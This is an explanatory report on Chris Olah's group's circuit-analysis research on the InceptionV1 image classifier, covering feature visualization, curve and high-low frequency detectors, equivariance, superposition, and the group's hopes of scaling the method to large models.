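# What vision-model interpretability researchers expected of circuit analysis, 2017 to 2021, and how those expectations have fared

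## Who were the Distill and Clarity researchers, and what were they trying to do?

Circuit analysis studies a neural network by working out what its individual parts detect, then reading the numerical connections between those parts roughly as one reads the lines of a program. A small group of researchers led by Chris Olah developed it between 2017 and 2021, first at Google Brain, a deep learning laboratory, and then at OpenAI, where they were the Clarity team. Most of the work appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal that Olah had co-founded, and most of it concerned a single image classifier, InceptionV1. The group suggested, usually as a hope or a conjecture, that the same kind of work would one day explain much larger systems.

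The researchers wanted to understand how trained networks do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as reliably telling one breed of dog from another in a photograph. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do such things, biologists would fight for the right to study it. Safety was also a motive. Testing covers only the cases that testers think of, and Olah worried about systems that do the right thing for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

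### How an image network computes

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The last layer produces one score for every label the network can give, such as "Labrador retriever", and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

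Each layer consists of neurons, which are detectors. To find a neuron's activation (how strongly it fires) at some position in the picture, the network takes the activations of the previous layer in a small patch around that position, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero. This last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols, the activation of neuron *j* at position (*x*, *y*) is

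$$a_j(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_{u,v} w_{ij}(u,v)\, a_i(x+u,\, y+v)\Big)$$

where *i* runs over the neurons of the previous layer, *u* and *v* run over the places in the patch, *w* holds the weights, and *b* is a constant. Suppose that two earlier neurons have activations of 2 and 1, that their weights are 0.5 and −3, and that the constant is zero. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the later neuron stays at zero. Remove the second signal and it rises to 1. Without the ReLU, any stack of layers would reduce to one big weighted sum, and depth would add nothing.

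The network applies the same weights at every position in the picture, which is called convolution, so a neuron that responds to floppy ears in the top left corner also responds to them in the bottom right. The group's early articles sometimes used "neuron" only for a detector at one position and "channel" for the detector as a whole. By 2020 the group mostly used "neuron" for the whole channel, and this report does the same from here on.

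Engineers choose the pattern of connections in advance. Training then gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on labeled pictures, so no one specifies by hand what a feature such as a floppy ear looks like.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network has 22 layers, many of which run convolutions of several sizes in parallel. It set a new state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest to label photographs from a very large collection. About a hundred of the contest's 1,000 classes are kinds of dog, which explains why dogs come up so often in this literature. According to *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019), the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for around 6.67% of images.

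In the 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (convolutional neural networks), Olah said InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, few enough that a team can hope to go through them by hand. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) gave another reason for using this network, which was that its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. They were still trying to find out why. Success on InceptionV1 may therefore be partly due to a favorable choice of network.

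### How feature visualization works

Olah told 80,000 Hours that neurons are like the variables of a computer program and weights are like its code. People can interpret the first layer's weights by looking at them, because those weights act on colors. A deeper weight connects, say, neuron 373 of one layer to neuron 447 of the next, and no one can interpret it without knowing what the two neurons respond to. Feature visualization was the group's main way of finding that out.

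The technique produces an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The group did not invent it: Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, credit Erhan and colleagues with the core idea, in 2009. It goes like this:

1. Choose a neuron and start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record how strongly the neuron fires across all positions.
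3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to the image. For every color value of every pixel, this tells how much the activation would rise if the value rose slightly.
4. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and go back to step 2.

This is gradient ascent on the input. Each step replaces the image *x* with *x* + η∇*a*(*x*), where *a* is the activation and η is a small step size. Training adjusts the network's weights, but here they stay fixed and only the image changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a refined version of this update and ran 2,560 steps for each image.

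The simple version, however, produces an image full of fine static that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. The researchers did not fully understand why. They traced part of the problem to layers that skip positions or pool several into one, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also thought the static was closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong.

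The fix is regularization, which constrains the image to stay closer to what a natural picture could be. One method is to penalize sharp differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image at every step, but this suppresses real edges along with the static. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. A third is to add a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic results, but a viewer can no longer tell what came from the network under study and what came from the second model.

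For their own pictures, the researchers relied on randomly shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and rescaling it by up to 5%. They also described the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its raw pixels, and scaled these so that all frequencies had equal energy. This improved the results a good deal, but they were not certain whether it only sped up the search or also steered it toward different images.

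As a check on the optimized images, the group also searched a collection of photographs for the ones that made a neuron fire most. Optimized images are better at isolating the cause, because everything in them is there because it raised the activation, while a photograph also contains things that merely accompany the cause. But an optimized image shows only one extreme case. One neuron's image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the group optimized several images at once and rewarded them for being different from each other, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Real photographs were broadly consistent with this, and they included one of a spoon whose texture and color were close to dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, and from such cases the group concluded that single neurons might not always be the right units to study. They did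 not expect the method to give a satisfactory understanding without other tools.

### From Google Brain to OpenAI and Anthropic

The work grew out of DeepDream, a 2015 program by Alexander Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka that made psychedelic pictures by amplifying whatever a layer of a network already responded to. Olah had joined Google Brain as an intern that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Who is Chris Olah?*, 2026). The 2017 article applied the same technique to individual neurons and came with pictures for every channel of InceptionV1. The team's announcement post (Google Research, *Feature Visualization*, 2017) described a progression through the layers, from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

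In a Google post titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) admitted that the pictures left out something important, which was how these neurons affect what the network does. The Distill article of the same title, published in March 2018, combined the pictures with attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributed to a given output. The estimate multiplied the neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises with it. A user could now see that a floppy-ear detector had fired at a certain spot and that this had raised the score for "Labrador retriever". At the same time, the team released its software as an open-source library called Lucid.

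A year later Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, moved from single images to an overview. They ran one million images through InceptionV1, recorded the activations at one random position in each, and laid these out on a flat map with similar ones close together. Then they divided the map into cells and made a picture of the average activation in each cell. The map suggested that the network used one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a gray whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the method worked about two times in five. Purpose-built attacks did much better, but people had devised these patches by looking inside the network.

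By then Olah was at OpenAI, where he led interpretability research from 2018 and had begun to study the weights, to try to explain how each neuron is built out of earlier ones. This work became the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in Distill with room for outside comment. The thread opened on March 10, 2020 with *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), all six of whom listed OpenAI as their affiliation. Gabriel Goh found the first of the recurring patterns that the group later called motifs. Nick Cammarata traced much larger circuits and studied the neurons that detect curves, while Ludwig Schubert analyzed a less intuitive family of neurons that respond to a change from fine to coarse texture. Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built much of the infrastructure, with help from Schubert and Cammarata.

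Schubert and Carter had also worked on the earlier articles. But the group was never quite the same as its employer's team. In the 2020 talk, Olah listed Carter, Mordvintsev and Arvind Satyanarayan among friends at other organizations. He also described an open chat channel with more than 300 members, of whom about 20 were active and about 10 were researchers working on circuits projects.

In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine well-known vision models (the announcement gives both numbers). It cut the time to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds and saved outsiders hundreds of hours of computation on graphics processors. It also gave each neuron its own web address, so if someone claimed that neuron 4c:447 was a car detector built from a wheel detector and a window detector, anyone could look at the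 neuron's visualizations.

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped found Anthropic, an AI company focused on the safety of large models. Quiroz-Gutierrez still described him as Anthropic's interpretability lead in June 2026.

On July 2, 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that might be extended indefinitely, though existing threads could still add articles. In *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021), they gave burnout among the journal's volunteers as one reason. On some early articles, the editors had put in more than 50 hours of unpaid help. They had also stopped believing in the idea behind the journal, which was that a formal venue would win academic credit for interactive articles. They concluded that open-minded institutions gave such credit anyway, and that conservative ones still did not give it when the articles appeared in a journal. The editors did not cite doubts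 about circuits research as a reason.

### The network as an object of natural science

Much interpretability work at the time aimed to explain single decisions. A standard tool was the saliency map, a heat map over a photograph that marks the pixels that most influenced the model's answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had objected in 2018 that a single pixel carries little meaning and that such a map covers only one class at a time. Their own interfaces still mostly explained single decisions, such as why a model classified a given photograph as a Labrador.

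By 2020 the aim was to reverse engineer neural networks. Olah began the talk by asking whether anyone can do this, and remarked that interpretability research generally does not try to. It would require correctly understanding all the neurons and then the weights that connect them, and neither step would be easy. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons "quite well", and said that no human being yet fully understood any non-trivial network. Olah thought that fully understanding even one, however much effort it took, would probably change the whole conversation about neural networks.

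Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out the program as three claims, which they called speculative. The claims were that networks are made of features that people can study and understand, that the weights between features form circuits that people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. They thought a strong version of a belief was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

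Interpretability had no agreed objects of study, methods or standards, which reminded Olah, Cammarata and colleagues of what the historian Thomas Kuhn wrote about sciences that lack a paradigm. Some researchers wanted to evaluate the work with benchmarks, and others wanted experiments with users, but both often test whether a method is useful rather than whether its findings are true. Olah and his colleagues proposed to study a network more as a biologist studies an organism, and to make falsifiable claims about it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

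This rigor limits scope, since a statement about a dozen neurons is much narrower than a statement about what a model will do. The researchers thought that, with enough effort, people could break the large statements down into small ones. They had not done this for any whole network, and the hope of explaining bigger systems depended on it.

The researchers took encouragement from the history of the microscope. By their account, it was little used as a scientific tool for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a collection of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Some people in interpretability feared that others saw their research as too qualitative to count as science, and the group replied that the discovery of cells had also been a qualitative result. That is a fair defense of close observation and drawing, but it does not settle whether neural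 networks contain anything as orderly as cells. The group's evidence on that point came mostly from InceptionV1, although they had also seen a couple of simple kinds of detector, such as curve detectors, in several other vision models.

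## What did taking InceptionV1 apart show?

Two of the three claims in *Zoom In* are that a person can find understandable features inside a single network, and understandable circuits that connect them. The essay treats a feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, such as 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another, though a single neuron is often enough. Olah and colleagues meant these "deliberately speculative" claims partly as statements of fact and partly as advice on how to study networks.

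Researchers disagreed about the claim about features. Some took it almost for granted that neurons were meaningful. Others thought that image networks relied mainly on texture or on patterns no one can interpret, and that a neuron that seemed to detect eyes would turn out to detect something else. Almost everyone accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, so the group chose curves, which are slightly more complex than edges, as a test case. Curves are easy to draw by computer, and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers deep, so a person can follow every connection back to the pixels.

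### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The main case is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer by the group's count. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The network developed these curve detectors while learning to label photographs, without being trained specifically to detect curves.

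Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four are based on which images make the neurons fire: optimized images, photographs, drawn curves and rotated pictures. The other three are based on the weights: how the network builds the detectors, what later neurons use them for, and whether a person can build a working copy by hand. The arguments aren't specific to curves, and the group intended them as a toolkit for studying any neuron.

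In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied in detail when curve neurons fire. They pointed out that "this neuron detects curves" can mean several things. It might mean that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany them. It might also mean that the neuron fires for curves of many sizes, colors and textures, or that it has no unrelated second function. A separate claim, about the whole family, is that its members together cover every orientation.

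Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers optimized the images to differ from each other. This is good evidence that curves make the neurons fire hardest, but a neuron that fires hardest for curves could still fire weakly for something unrelated.

To study the weaker cases, the researchers looked at how one neuron, number 379 in mixed3b, responded to ImageNet photographs. It fired in 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from curves at the neuron's preferred angle, and the weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Straight lines mostly left the neuron near its threshold. The most negative pre-activation values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

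The neuron responded to curves rather than clocks, although many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks. The researchers found this by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gives the exact contribution of each neuron in that layer to the sum, and then making images from the contributions.

Without seeing the activations, Cammarata also labeled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images or curves at an opposing angle. The labels agreed well with how strongly the neuron fired. But strong activations are so rare that the neuron seemed to fire weakly or not at all for most of the images labeled as curves.

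The researchers responded by weighting each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. If an activation of *a* occurs with probability *p*(*a*), it contributes *a* · *p*(*a*) to a neuron's average. Suppose that in ninety cases a neuron's activation is 1, and in two cases it is 50. The two strong cases contribute 100 to the total, and the ninety weak ones contribute 90. For the neuron they studied, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the average activation by this measure.

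Cammarata and colleagues attributed the remainder to labeling errors and noisy images. After looking at hundreds of pictures, Cammarata was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions, and the images made from contributions often showed curves that the labels had missed. The researchers suggested that the neuron was a superhuman curve detector in such cases. That may be right, but the neurons that feed it are mostly line and curve detectors, so an image made from their activity would tend to look curved even if the photograph contained no curve. If photographs were the only evidence, 55% would be a fairly weak result.

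Drawn curves gave a cleaner test, because the researchers could choose the angle and curvature exactly. Simple drawings were surprisingly effective, and the best ones raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the photographs. Color and brightness made little difference. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges within a narrow band of angles. This suggested that they might respond to any shape pointing the right way, so the researchers drew two straight lines meeting at a corner, then rounded the corner in steps. The neurons fired somewhat when one of the lines matched the direction of their preferred curve, and their strongest response rose with every step toward a smooth arc.

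The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature changed the detectors' activation by several standard deviations. The researchers described the detectors as fragile and had seen the same problem in simple edge detectors as early as the second layer.

In the remaining test of firing, the researchers gradually rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons. As the photographs turned, that neuron fired less and the next one fired more. The angles the ten neurons detect roughly span the circle, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported additional curve detectors in the gaps, found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features.

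### Reading the wiring

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and from smaller, cruder curve detectors in the layer before, mixed3a. Each pair of neurons has a 5 by 5 grid of weights between them, one weight for each position in the patch. (InceptionV1 actually computes this step in two stages, and the group multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores one ReLU.)

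When an early detector and a later one respond most strongly to the same angle, the large positive weights in this grid form an arc. At each point along the arc, the early detector increases the later neuron's activation if it detects a small piece of curve running in the right direction. When the two respond most strongly to opposing angles, the weights along the arc are negative.

An invented example with only three positions shows the arithmetic. Let the weights from the matching early detector be 0.8 at each position and those from the opposing one −0.6. A matching curve makes the matching detector fire at 1 in all three places:

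$$3 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 2.4$$

The later neuron therefore fires at 2.4. An opposing curve makes the opposing detector fire instead:

$$3 \times (-0.6) \times 1 = -1.8$$

The ReLU turns this into zero, and the later neuron stays silent.

Cammarata and colleagues found that the early curve detectors also fire weakly for curves turned by 180 degrees, and called these responses echoes. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, plausibly because the negative weights cancel them. Suppose that each early detector in the example has an echo of 0.3. An opposing curve then gives 3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.72 through the matching detector, so with positive weights alone the later neuron would fire for the wrong curve. The negative weights bring the sum to 0.72 − 1.8 = −1.08, and the neuron stays at zero. A matching curve loses a little to the other detector's echo but still gives 2.4 − 0.54 = 1.86.

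The real weights are more detailed than this. For instance, if the early detector is tilted slightly from the later one, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two match best. One can also trace how curves are built further back, through lines to the edge detectors near the input. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar circuit, from color contrasts to lines to curves, in an image network with a very different architecture.

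In the next layer, curve detectors feed neurons that clearly benefit from curve information, such as detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. A circle detector combines curves that bend around a common center. But it can be hard to tell whether a neuron detects a curve or an object. Neuron 406 in mixed4a at first looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with some odd responses at other angles, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues gave it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

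### Building a copy by hand

If the researchers had understood the algorithm, they should have been able to write it themselves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network and set its weights by hand, with no training. They followed the general plan they had found in InceptionV1, in which edges combine into lines, lines into early curves, and lines and early curves into full curves. At each stage, the positive weights run along the shape that the next neuron detects, and each kind of neuron comes in rotated copies. Olah made the first version, and Cammarata extended it for publication.

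The researchers showed the same drawn curves to the handmade and natural neurons. The handmade neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations but were less robust to color and texture. According to Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI* (2023), a list of open problems in interpretability, the researchers also inserted the handmade neurons into InceptionV1 and mostly recovered the original performance. Nanda suggested that others try adding color and find out how much of the performance a better copy could recover.

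A working copy built from the theory is more convincing than a plausible story about the weights, because a badly mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not have produced neurons that detect curves at all. The copy shows that the algorithm is sufficient for drawn curves. But drawn curves are the inputs on which such a copy should do best, and InceptionV1's own neurons might do other things as well.

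### The same circuit at every angle

The researchers did not have to work out ten separate circuits, because the ten detectors share one pattern of weights, turned to different angles. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, called this equivariance, after a term from mathematics. A function *f* is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

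$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

For the curve family, *x* is an image, *f*(*x*) is the list of ten activations at one position, and *g* is a rotation of 36 degrees, one tenth of a full turn, about that position. When *g* acts on the list, it moves every activation along by one place. In a perfectly regular family, an image that gave the activations (5, 1, 0, …, 0) would give (0, 5, 1, 0, …, 0) after the rotation. InceptionV1's curve detectors satisfy the equation only approximately, partly because of the gaps.

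Ten early detectors and ten later ones make 100 pairs, each with its own grid of weights. If only the difference between the two angles matters, ten grids describe all of them. Early layers contain other symmetries too. In *Interpretability* (2021), written for a call for research proposals by the funder Open Philanthropy, Olah estimated that equivariance can simplify early circuits by a factor of as much as 50. That would reduce the curve circuit's roughly 50,000 parameters to around 1,000 numbers to explain.

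Olah and colleagues found families based on color and size as well as angle. Circle detectors, for example, come in many sizes, with small ones in earlier layers and large ones in later layers. Toward the middle of the network, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs more common, presumably because photographs show many dogs facing left or right and very few upside down. No geometric transformation fully describes some looser families, such as versions of a dog-head detector for long and short snouts.

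The transformation can also disappear at a later layer. Some neurons combine detectors of the same color contrast at every angle, so they respond to one color in the center and another around it, whichever way the picture is turned. The weights in this circuit have the same form as those that create rotated detectors from unrotated ones, with inputs and outputs swapped.

The researchers worried that, in sorting thousands of neurons by eye, they might see families where there were none. To test this, they trained a network loosely modeled on InceptionV1, forcing half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the rest to ignore rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 were real, similar ones should appear among the forced copies. The researchers found curve detectors there, along with detectors of object boundaries and of fur that parts in a particular direction. This supports the idea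 that these features naturally go together with rotation. It is weaker evidence about what a good classifier needs, since nobody had tuned the new network and its accuracy was terrible.

### A feature nobody had guessed

Curve detectors are easy to believe in because neuroscientists had already found such neurons in animals, and anyone designing a vision system might include them. Finding them in InceptionV1 leaves open the possibility that circuit analysis works only for features people can think of in advance.

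*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a. They fire when one side of an image patch contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency). One of them responded to photographs of a microphone's metal lattice and a hummingbird's head feathers, each in focus against a blurry background. It also responded to the text of a watermark, where no object ends. So the neurons respond to a change in texture, which often, but not always, marks the edge of an object.

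The researchers tested the family with optimized images, photographs and drawn patterns, much as they had tested the curve detectors. They found that each neuron prefers a limited range of angles and that together the neurons cover the full circle. They then looked at the weights. A network could build an angled detector in at least two ways, by combining earlier detectors that already have an angle or by placing two kinds of angle-free input side by side. The strongest inputs to all the detectors came from the same two groups of neurons, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse textures. Each detector has positive weights from one group on one side and negative weights from that group on the other side, and the signs are reversed for the second group.

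To check that the two groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simpler parts. This gave one combination of neurons for fine texture and one for coarse. They then tested these combinations on drawn textures at many angles and frequencies. The response depended on frequency and hardly at all on angle, as it should if the account was right.

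One earlier neuron already detects contrasts between textures, but its weights to a later detector at the same angle look like those of an ordinary fine-texture neuron, perhaps because it responds more strongly to fine patterns. One would expect a stripe of positive weights down the middle instead.

In the next layer, the family mainly helps detect object boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest overall connections to it, eight detect some sort of boundary. Their responses mostly don't depend on which side is the detailed one, which makes sense for a boundary. Some neurons also have strong negative weights from the family where an object should continue unbroken. Nobody had expected to find this feature, but it fits into the rest of the network about as neatly as curves do.

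### Dog heads and cars

Olah and colleagues offered a dog-head circuit spanning four layers to show that people can also read the weights between more abstract features, a question that evidence about textures and curves leaves mostly open. Two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, run side by side for three layers and inhibit each other at every step. They then join in neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

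The weights also encode position. Neurons that detect a head together with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. The final neurons respond to left-facing and right-facing heads in slightly different areas, so that the snouts can end up at the same point.

The researchers were somewhat surprised that the network handled the two cases separately and then combined them, a motif they called "unioning over cases". Training could have produced something much cruder, such as a neuron that fires for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Because the pathways inhibit each other, the circuit also behaves a bit like an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

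The case for the dog-head circuit is less complete than the one for curves. Some parts of a head also influence the final neurons directly, without going through the left and right pathways. In 2020 the group had not yet tested its account by editing the weights, and it had no handmade dog-head detector to compare with the original.

The car circuit starts out just as neatly, with a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars by combining windows at the top of its patch with wheels at the bottom. But Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs, rather than keeping it in one car neuron.

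One of these neurons can fire because of a dog or a car, and a person looking at that neuron alone cannot tell which. The network can still recover the difference from the pattern across several neurons, as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together. The researchers called this superposition and thought it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. They were struck that InceptionV1 had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, which made it hard to dismiss polysemantic neurons as a failure to separate the two.

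Neurons with several meanings are a serious problem for circuit analysis. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and no one can interpret that weight without working out which relationships matter. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" such neurons into pure features, or to train networks that don't form them, but in 2020 they could do neither.

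### How much of the network this covered

By 2021, Olah estimated that about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons had been reverse engineered, which matches the estimate in the 2020 talk. No other modern network had been reverse engineered to nearly that extent. The curve circuit, with 50,000 parameters, was the largest anyone had reverse engineered, but it was still many orders of magnitude smaller than the language models of the time.

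The 30% is the share of neurons, not weights, that the researchers thought they understood. Understanding those neurons did not necessarily let anyone explain 30% of the network's answers, because a photograph's label depends on all the layers together, including the neurons that nobody had explained. The researchers also understood some neurons much better than others, since they had spent months on some and only a few minutes on many others.

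Even a well-understood neuron can have inputs that nobody has explained. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the curve detectors' weights to suggest a second cause of firing, but they acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Many small weights may together have a large effect. In the invented example above, 120 extra weights of −0.02, each from a neuron firing at 1, would add up to −2.4 and cancel the matching curve completely. Cancellation on that scale does not seem to happen in InceptionV1, since its curve detectors do respond to curves. The small weights could still affect less clear-cut cases, and they may be partly why the handmade copy was not as good as the original.

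Olah suggested three ways to decide whether someone has fully reverse engineered a network, or a part of one:

- The person can take as given what each neuron in one layer detects, show that the weights then produce the features claimed for the next layer, and repeat this through the network.
- The person has a theory that explains every parameter. The weights from a certain wheel detector to a car detector, for example, must be positive at the bottom and nowhere else, because that is where cars have wheels.
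- The person can rebuild the network with handwritten weights, without consulting the original.

Olah thought the work on curve circuits had "roughly" achieved all three. That seems fair for the handwritten weights, but it is harder to accept for the theory of every parameter, given how many small weights the group had left unexplained a year earlier.

Editing the weights was a less straightforward test than the group had first suggested. Olah wrote in 2021 that the effects are sometimes predictable, but that changing a parameter often has no simple effect on the model's behavior, even when one fully understands that part of the model. Nanda later proposed testing the curve circuit more strictly with causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace the activity that their explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behavior persists. Nanda expected that adapting the method to images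 would take significant conceptual work, because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create for images.

Cammarata and colleagues had expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took them months. They did not think every family would take that long. In their experience, they could usually see a neuron's main function after a few seconds of looking at its optimized image and the photographs that activate it, and they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance.

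## Why did they expect the method to reach much larger models?

The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and the largest language models of 2021 had hundreds of billions. Olah called this difference in scale the main downside of circuits research, but still thought it more likely than not that researchers could overcome it. He gave his reasons mainly in three places.

The earliest source is a forum post by Evan Hubinger from November 2019, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do more or less anything people can.) Hubinger wrote it after much discussion with Olah, but warned that it was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed. Olah commented that it was "pretty accurate", but credited many of the ideas to colleagues and to friends at other institutions, and added that not all of them would agree, especially about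 safety. The post is therefore good evidence of Olah's views in 2019 but weaker evidence of the group's.

The 80,000 Hours interview, from August 2021, is useful because it gives Olah's own words, though spoken ones. The third record is Olah's text for Open Philanthropy's request for proposals, which the foundation's Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead posted that October. Open Philanthropy was offering up to $1 million per proposal over two years, so the text mostly describes work he wanted people to do and contains few predictions.

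### Decompiling a network

In Hubinger's account, Olah hoped to turn a neural network's weights into code that people can understand, much as a decompiler turns machine instructions back into readable source code. The code might be gigantic, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah's basic intuition was that networks do learn meaningful features, so people willing to inspect every neuron could eventually understand them all.

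According to the 2021 text, Olah wanted code in particular because engineers can read ordinary code and reason about it, and so catch problems that their tests miss. Ben Pace, commenting on Hubinger's post, called the Linux idea "breathtakingly ambitious" but pointed out that it is typically very hard to secure a codebase that was not built with security in mind, a task that would remain even with a perfect decompiler.

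Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked what "faithful" meant. If it meant exactly the same outputs for the same inputs, Dai thought that was impossible, because networks work with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel is discrete. If it meant capturing only the important elements, Dai didn't see how that would work either.

Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team replied after discussing the answer with Olah, but did not claim to represent Olah. Goh agreed that exactly identical outputs were nearly impossible because of how computers round numbers. The team was interested in "effectively identical" behavior, which Goh provisionally defined as being able to swap the interpretable network in for the original without affecting final accuracy. Under this definition, researchers can round weights or delete ones that make no difference, but they cannot settle for a simpler model that only approximates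 the original. Goh also thought that people can understand numerical code perfectly well, citing SIFT, a hand-designed algorithm for finding distinctive points in images.

Accuracy is a fairly loose standard, however. Suppose the original and the replacement each mislabel 7 of 100 test pictures. Their accuracy is identical, but if their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 14 pictures. Equal accuracy on ordinary photographs is also weak evidence of how the two compare on unusual inputs, which especially worried Olah.

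The three tests of full understanding in Olah's 2021 text are more demanding, because they require explaining the network's weights as well as matching its behavior. One test requires a layer-by-layer proof, and Olah noted that the same procedure could verify some kinds of safety claims. Ideally, a theory of the weights would also predict them before anyone looked, although such a theory is hard to develop without looking. Olah called fully understanding one modern network an "aspirational goal", and wrote that reaching it would still leave researchers far from a general method for networks of any size. Olah also acknowledged that the plan relied heavily on the assumption that humans can understand every feature.

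The group came closest to testing Goh's definition when it put its handmade curve detectors into InceptionV1. According to Paul Christiano's *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), setting the natural curve neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and the handmade ones recovered half of that loss. The network ended up within about 1.7% of its original accuracy, which is consistent with Nanda's summary that the handmade neurons mostly recovered the original performance, but the copy was not faithful by Goh's definition.

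Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), thought this was the right kind of experiment and that a full success would be stronger evidence than anything else known about neural networks. But the result was preliminary, and the sample was so small that the true effect could be very different. Zeroing neurons might also be unusually harmful to a network, in which case a crude replacement with roughly the right statistics could recover half the loss even if researchers understood little.

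### The routes to larger models

When 80,000 Hours asked how the analysis could scale, Olah started with the most naive option, which was to keep studying circuits the same way in larger networks. This wasn't the option Olah would have bet on most, but Olah thought it was more plausible than people might expect.

One reason was that features often seem to become crisper as models get stronger. Weak models may lack the capacity to form the right concepts and so form muddled ones instead. Hubinger described a curve that Olah liked to draw, in which very simple models are easy to interpret, somewhat larger ones are confusing, and clarity then rises again until about human level. Beyond that level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien. The evidence in 2019 was thin, and came from comparisons such as that of InceptionV1 with AlexNet, an older image classifier that was harder to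 interpret.

The other reason was motifs, or recurring patterns in circuits. The idea came from systems biology, where Uri Alon and others had looked for such patterns in biological networks. Some motifs, such as a neuron combining two cases, do little to simplify a circuit. But equivariance had simplified the curve circuit by a factor of 50. The size of that factor encouraged Olah, because the gap to large models spans several orders of magnitude and small improvements would never close it.

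The 50-fold saving depended on rotated copies, which become rarer even within InceptionV1, and Olah did not know what would take their place in a language model. The 2021 text includes a fictional success story in which most of a language model consists of a few large families of neurons. One family stores facts, and its neurons differ in only a few parameters.

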